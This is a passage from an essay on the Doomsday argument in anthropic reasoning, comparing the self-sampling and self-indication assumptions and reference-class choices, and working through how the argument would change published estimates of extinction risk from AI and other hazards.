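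We have no such survey, so we don't know what proportion of civilisations die out early. An early birth rank is then evidence that the proportion is high, as in the earlier calculation with an uncertain chance of doom. SIA removes this shift too, since it favours universes whose civilisations last longer and have more members. Neal's method gives the same answer, because the number of civilisations that reach a 60 billionth member does not depend on how long they last after that.

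Fergus Simpson argues in *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) that there is still a shift even if you accept SIA. He puts everyone from every civilisation into one pool, draws one person, and looks at that person's rank within their own civilisation. The chance that the total number of humans exceeds N is then the number born so far divided by N. With about 100 billion births so far and 140 million more each year, he gets a 13 per cent chance of extinction this century, or roughly 0.2 per cent a year, and even odds of surviving another 700 years.

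These figures don't use an estimate of any hazard. This year's births are 0.14 per cent of all births to date, and the annual risk is slightly higher because Simpson allows for uncertainty about past births. His formula gives a risk of about 42 per cent over five centuries. He assumes that annual births stay constant and that the sizes of civilisations follow a Pareto distribution, in which small ones are common and huge ones rare. His prior for the smallest possible size spreads belief evenly over powers of ten.

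Simpson's argument depends most on a less obvious assumption, that the average size of a civilisation varies independently of the total number of observers in the universe. For any given total, if civilisations are a thousand times smaller, there must be a thousand times as many of them, and so a thousand times as many people with a rank like yours. Giving more weight to universes with more observers, as SIA does, therefore doesn't cancel the shift. But it is hard to see why civilisations that die sooner should be more numerous. How often intelligent life arises presumably depends on chemistry and evolution, long before anyone invents nuclear weapons. If average size instead varies independently of the number of civilisations, SIA cancels the shift again. Simpson's formula then reduces to the vague prior that Gott used, which gives no forecast until someone chooses an upper limit.

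### The dispute since 2024

Adelstein argues for SIA with an example of what rejecting it would imply. Suppose a device will destroy the world only if a random number generator, choosing from 1 to 50, produces 47, and that humanity will otherwise have a very long future. With a Bayes factor of 1,000, the Doomsday argument raises the chance of a 47 from 2 per cent to about 95 per cent. Adelstein thinks it absurd that a number's later consequences should make it more likely to come up. Leslie could have avoided this example, since he left known, indeterministic chances unchanged, but someone who applies the Self-Sampling Assumption without that exception cannot avoid it.

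Adelstein also describes a presumptuous philosopher who reasons without SIA. Archaeologists find strong evidence of quadrillions of prehistoric people just like us, and the philosopher tells them that their data must be wrong, because we would then be surprisingly late. This seems at least as bad as telling physicists to cancel an experiment. It does not show that SIA is right, and Adelstein accepts that SIA favours a universe in which every possible person exists. Ćirković (2001), in *Is Many Likelier Than Few?*, had already granted that SIA cancels the shift exactly, but rejected SIA as ad hoc and because it has implausible consequences of this kind.

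SIA removes only the shift that comes from birth rank, and it can raise the estimated risk of extinction by another route. Katja Grace argued in 2010 that if something prevents most life from spreading visibly through space, SIA favours an obstacle that comes late, which we may still have to face, because more observers like us then exist before it strikes. Adelstein replies that an infinite universe would contain equally many such observers either way, but calls the answer speculative. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) raises the related difficulty that SIA favours a crowded universe, yet astronomers have found no other civilisations, so SIA's supporters seem to need something that suppresses observers. The lack of detections is weak evidence for now, because astronomers have searched for only a small part of the possible signals.

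Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (October 2026) reintroduce the Doomsday factor in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*. They start from Neal's evidence that somebody has all your memories, and add that you are that person. If there are N people in all, they give this second fact a probability of 1/N. In Bostrom's example, the odds of Doom Soon therefore rise by a factor of 1,000, as Leslie's argument requires.

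They add the extra step because Neal's method lets people infer too much about alien life. They imagine a woman who has spent her whole life in a jail cell and begins with no idea, even to the nearest power of ten, how often life arises on suitable planets. Under Neal's method, her existence alone makes her 99.9 per cent sure that life arises on more than one in a thousand of them. With the extra step, she learns only that the universe was likely to produce at least one observer, which is a much more sensible conclusion.

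Brewer and colleagues must also accept the Doomsday argument in reverse. Neal had asked what the last human alive should think about the past. By the same reasoning, this person should suspect that far fewer people had ever lived than historical records indicate. Brewer and colleagues call this correct, but add that the last human would have strong evidence about past populations, and that any statistical method misleads some of the people who use it.

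They compare their rule to a simulation that creates a universe and reports the details of one inhabitant, chosen at random. As Greenberg would say, nobody ran such a simulation to produce you. They instead defend the equal chances by symmetry, much as you would give each door in a game show the same chance of hiding the prize. But their rule gives Leslie his full shift only if the pool consists of humans. If it includes Bostrom's two million civilisations, whose total membership you already know, 1/N is the same whether humanity is small or large, so the risk stays at 5 per cent.

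## Which observers count, and what does the argument add to estimates of AI risk?

Leslie thought it made little practical difference which observers you count. Bostrom's chapter *The Doomsday Argument* quotes his reasons from Leslie's 1996 book. If no disaster happens, the next few centuries will be full of people who are human by anybody's definition. We can therefore use the argument as a warning about those centuries even if we can't decide whether some remote descendant is human. Leslie also thought it unlikely that human thought would move into machines within that time in a way that led people to call the machines "human".

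For longer futures, he let the reference class depend on the question being asked. He compared this to drawing a red ball from an urn that may also hold green ones. *A Third Route to the Doomsday Argument* (Franceschi, 2009) explains that you can treat it as a red ball and estimate how many red balls there are, or as a red-or-green ball and estimate the number of both. Bayes' theorem works either way. Likewise, Leslie would let you count descendants with three arms or godlike intelligence if you want to know how long they will last, and leave them out if you are interested only in people like us.

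This freedom seems to allow absurd classes, such as everyone born in the same week as you or later. You are bound to be among the first members of that class, so humanity should apparently have ended almost as soon as you were born. Leslie replied, crediting Carter, that the prior probability of such a sudden end is tiny, so nothing alarming follows.

A tiny prior gives less protection than he hoped. His own prior of 5 per cent, spread evenly over five centuries, is about two in a million for any given week. At the recent birth rate, 2.5 million people are born in a week and 13 billion in a century, so the Bayes factor for extinction that week rather than a century later is about 5,200. That raises the probability from two in a million to about 1 per cent. If the alternative is a future with 200 trillion people, the same prior gives a probability of more than 99 per cent.

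Bostrom's objection is that one prior can give incompatible answers. Suppose you are sure that people who know that Francis Crick and James Watson discovered the structure of DNA will die out exactly when humanity does. From the hazards alone, you put the probability that this happens before 2100 at 25 per cent. You could count all humans, or only those who know about Crick and Watson. The totals in this table are invented:

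| Reference class | Total if humanity ends by 2100 | Total otherwise | Bayes factor | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All humans | 130 billion | 1.3 trillion | 10 | 77% |
| People who know about Crick and Watson | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 100 | 97% |

Both rows give the probability of the same event, so they can't both be right. To get 77 per cent from the second row, you would have to start from about 3 per cent instead of 25. Bostrom calls such adjusted figures arbitrary, because they no longer reflect what you think about the hazards.

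The 3 per cent can, however, be derived by treating yourself as a random human. If humanity ends by 2100, 1 in 13 of all humans will have known about Crick and Watson, compared with 10 in 13 if it lasts longer. The fact that you know about them therefore favours the longer future by 10 to 1, which lowers the probability of extinction by 2100 from 25 per cent to 3. The factor of 100 then raises it to 77 per cent. So Leslie's adjustment can work, but only if you first accept all humans as the starting class, and the adjustment gives you no reason to do that.

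Brewer and colleagues use similar arithmetic to argue that the choice of class doesn't affect substantive conclusions, as long as the class is large enough. Their example is a woman born in Wales who wants to compare its population with that of the United States. She can treat herself as a random member of those two populations, or of the population of the United Kingdom and North America. The larger pool changes the formula, but the Welsh share of that pool is the United Kingdom's share multiplied by the Welsh share of the United Kingdom, so she can deal with the two proportions separately.

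They leave the formal theory to later work and warn that beliefs about such quantities are usually connected. This matters for the Doomsday argument because widening the class from humans to all minds leaves the estimate for humans unchanged only if the human share of all minds is independent of how many humans there will be. If machines replaced us, the two would be connected, because the takeover would be the reason there were few humans.

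Bostrom can rule out reference classes that include rocks or leave out everyone born before you, as well as the use of two classes in the same calculation. Many classes remain, and he came to think that choosing among them is partly subjective. Neal regards the choice of class as the argument's biggest problem, and thinks that reasonable changes to it could easily alter the resulting probabilities by a factor of ten.

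The philosopher Andreas Mogensen sets the objection aside in *Doomsday rings twice*. He points out that every inference from frequencies needs a reference class, and that we don't give up such inferences just because the class is hard to choose. This is true, but an insurer who puts customers in the wrong class will eventually see more of them die than expected, and nobody can check a class for the whole of humanity in that way.

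### If machines count

Leslie's assumption about machines was already doubtful in 2002, when Bostrom replied that many people who had thought seriously about the matter expected machines with human-level thought by 2050. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a research review, reports that a rapidly growing number of research leaders think artificial general intelligence, which would match people at most mental work, is feasible within decades or even years.

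Leslie counted replacement by computers as extinction in his list of hazards, which fits his doubt that computers would ever be conscious. Suppose that machines wipe out humanity and then create vast numbers of machine minds. This is Doom Soon if only humans count as observers, but not if the machines count too, because the total number of observers is then very large.

The choice makes a big difference to an estimate of AI risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), in an updated version, reports that as of March 2026 users of the forecasting website Metaculus gave human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 a mean probability of 5 per cent. About 3 points of this came from AI. Leslie's rise from 5 to 30 per cent takes a Bayes factor of 8.14. He was estimating the risk over five centuries, so combining his factor with the Metaculus figures is only an illustration. Assume that the machines would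 become as numerous as humans would have been in a long future:

| Future | Prior | Posterior if only humans count | Posterior if machines count too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from other causes, with no successors | 2% | 12% | 14.3% |
| Machines replace humans and multiply | 3% | 18% | 2.6% |
| Humanity has a long future | 95% | 70% | 83.1% |

If only humans count as observers, the argument makes both kinds of extinction six times as probable. Your birth rank is equally likely whether a virus or a computer kills everyone, so AI still accounts for three fifths of the total risk. If the dangers come at different times, the two risks increase by only roughly the same factor. About 118 billion humans will ever have lived if extinction comes in ten years, and about 182 billion if it comes in five centuries, so your birth rank is about 1.5 times as likely given the earlier date.

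If machines also count as observers, the estimated risk from AI falls slightly, from 3 per cent to 2.6 per cent, because your position as one of the early observers would be as improbable if AI took over as if humans had a long future.

Counting machines as observers can also make the argument much more alarming. Suppose that surviving humans would share the future with machine minds, and that every long future contains a thousand times as many observers as the table assumes. Extinction without successors is then the only future in which your position is at all ordinary, and its probability rises from 2 per cent to over 99 per cent.

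Bostrom (1998) drew a more cheerful conclusion from a similar thought in *Re: Leslie's "The End of the World"*, an email to the economist Robin Hanson. If biological and post-biological minds belong to one class, your being biological suggests that post-biological minds will never vastly outnumber biological ones. Hanson objected to putting them in one class. Bostrom thought it was unclear whether they belonged together, and suspected that this question might offer a loophole for people who hope to become post-biological.

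Pereira (2017), in *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that we will probably never create superintelligent AI. To explain why you are human when other animals with some consciousness are so much more common, he weights each moment of experience by the size of the mind that has it. A person then counts for much more than a mouse, and a superintelligent machine would count for much more than a person. If such machines came to account for most conscious experience, weighted this way, you would probably be one. Since you aren't, he infers that they probably never will, and therefore that we probably won't build them.

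This conclusion is too specific. Any number of unconscious machines, however intelligent, could exist without making your position unusual, and they could kill everyone. A nuclear war next year would also explain why you are not a machine, if it prevented conscious machines from being built. The weighting is uncertain too, since Pereira suggests only that a future measure of consciousness might supply it.

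The evidence may also be weaker than he thinks. Brewer and colleagues show that if their Welsh woman starts out treating every possible Welsh share of the two countries' combined population as equally likely, her birth in Wales raises the probability that Wales is the larger country from 50 to 75 per cent. If you start out treating every possible human share of all minds as equally likely, being human raises the probability that humans are the majority by the same amount.

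A successor could also be descended from us. Franceschi imagines that our subspecies dies out while a more advanced human subspecies lives on. The Doomsday shift would then be correct if we count only our subspecies, but harmless if we also count its successors. He gives even odds that the shift applies to our subspecies and even odds that successors appear, which leaves a one-quarter probability that we die out without successors. These even odds come from a rule for complete ignorance, but we know something about whether humans are about to change into something else, and a successor is reassuring only if it didn't kill us.

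Neal notes that if our descendants put computers in their brains before they colonise the galaxy, they may no longer belong to our reference class. The argument would then give us no reason to doubt that they will colonise it.

### Reducing the risk

Leslie presented the argument as a reason for caution and not for despair. He hoped that people who thought extinction more likely would do more to prevent it. Even in his pessimistic 2010 article, Leslie said we should work to make our chances of colonising the galaxy as high as possible. The arithmetic supports him if the Bayes factor is moderate. Here is the effect of halving the risk from every hazard:

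| Bayes factor | Risk of extinction before | Risk after halving the hazards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no Doomsday shift) | 5% | 2.5% |
| 8.14 (from Leslie's figures) | 30% | 17% |
| 1,000 (from Bostrom's two totals) | 98% | 96% |

With Leslie's factor, the same precautions lower the risk by about 13 percentage points instead of 2.5, so they look about five times as valuable. Halving only the AI risk, which accounts for 3 of the original 5 points, would lower the total from 30 per cent to 23 per cent. With a factor of 1,000, however, halving all the hazards achieves very little. The original risk would have to fall from 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent to give an even chance of survival.

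Leslie's case for caution also depends on why the estimate rose. If it rose because you gave a 1 in 2,700 probability to inevitable doom, as in the version with an uncertain chance of doom, most of the 30 per cent comes from the inevitable case, where precautions are useless. Halving the ordinary risk then lowers the total only to about 28 per cent, which brings the conclusion much closer to despair.

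Mogensen reaches a similar difficulty with an argument based on how important we seem to be instead of our birth rank. Humanity can now destroy itself but has not yet spread to other planets, a situation the astronomer Carl Sagan called "the time of perils". People alive today may therefore be able to change the probability that trillions of others will ever live. Mogensen measures a person's importance by the largest expected difference, good or bad, that any action open to them would make to the value of human history.

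In his example, 10 billion people live during the time of perils, and nobody else is as important. If humanity ends soon, with a total of 100 billion people, these 10 billion are the most important 10 per cent. If it survives and the total reaches 100 trillion, they are the most important 0.01 per cent. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, being one of them favours early extinction by 1,000 to 1, so a 5 per cent probability of early extinction again rises to 98 per cent.

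Mogensen accepts that the Self-Indication Assumption cancels the shift from birth rank, but argues that it can't also cancel the shift from importance. You know your place and time, which exactly one person occupies whether humanity's total is small or large. This knowledge favours the small total by 1,000 to 1, which cancels the opposite shift that the assumption derives from your existence. Your place and time also imply that you are among the first 100 billion people, so learning your exact birth rank adds nothing. They don't imply that you are important, so he treats your importance as new evidence.

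On Mogensen's own numbers, your importance doesn't seem to be further evidence that humanity will end early. Once you know that you are among the first 100 billion people, the chance of being one of the 10 billion important ones is 1 in 10 whether or not trillions more come later, so the Bayes factor from your importance is 1. The two facts should have the same combined weight whichever you learn first, although Mogensen says that the result depends on the order. Here that weight is 1,000 to 1 in favor of a smaller total population, which the Self-Indication Assumption cancels exactly.

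Somebody who rejects that assumption must still respond to Mogensen's shift. He considers whether we might be less unusual if the danger continued, but a risk of 15 per cent in every century would make extinction within 450 years more likely than not. He prefers to conclude that we have almost no influence over humanity's long-term future. We would then not be especially important, and the argument would give no reason to expect extinction. He is unsure whether reducing extinction risk should remain a high priority for people who accept this.

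### Published estimates

Leslie's posterior estimate of extinction risk has occasionally appeared alongside ordinary risk estimates. Bostrom (2009) listed Leslie's figure of 30 per cent with the astronomer Martin Rees's view that our odds of surviving the 21st century are no better than even, and noted that Leslie's figure was "partly based on the controversial 'Doomsday argument'".

ÓhÉigeartaigh's 2025 review does not mention Leslie or the argument. For natural hazards, it cites a calculation, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived, that puts the risk of extinction below 1 in 870,000 a year. AI has no such record, so the review relies on expert judgement. The philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in 6 from all causes. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the wording of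 the question, gave at least a 10 per cent probability to human extinction or something equally bad. ÓhÉigeartaigh says that such judgements include some guesswork, since no similar species has gone extinct to learn from.

The estimates that circulated in 2026 have the same basis. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes the head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. She also lists 10 to 25 per cent for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and over 95 per cent for the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. These numbers have no agreed method behind them, and she dismisses them as hunches. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers asks whether AI systems could want anything and how they might come to kill us.

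None of these estimates includes a stated adjustment for birth rank. They rest on hazards and judgement alone, so anyone who accepts Leslie's argument should treat them as priors. Leslie's factor of 8.14 would raise an estimate of 10 per cent to 48 per cent, but one of 95 per cent only to 99 per cent. Ord's figures also cover disasters that people survive. If you treat all these disasters as extinction and make the same assumptions as in the table of three futures, his 10 per cent risk from AI becomes 37 per cent if only humans count as observers and 7 per cent if machines count too.
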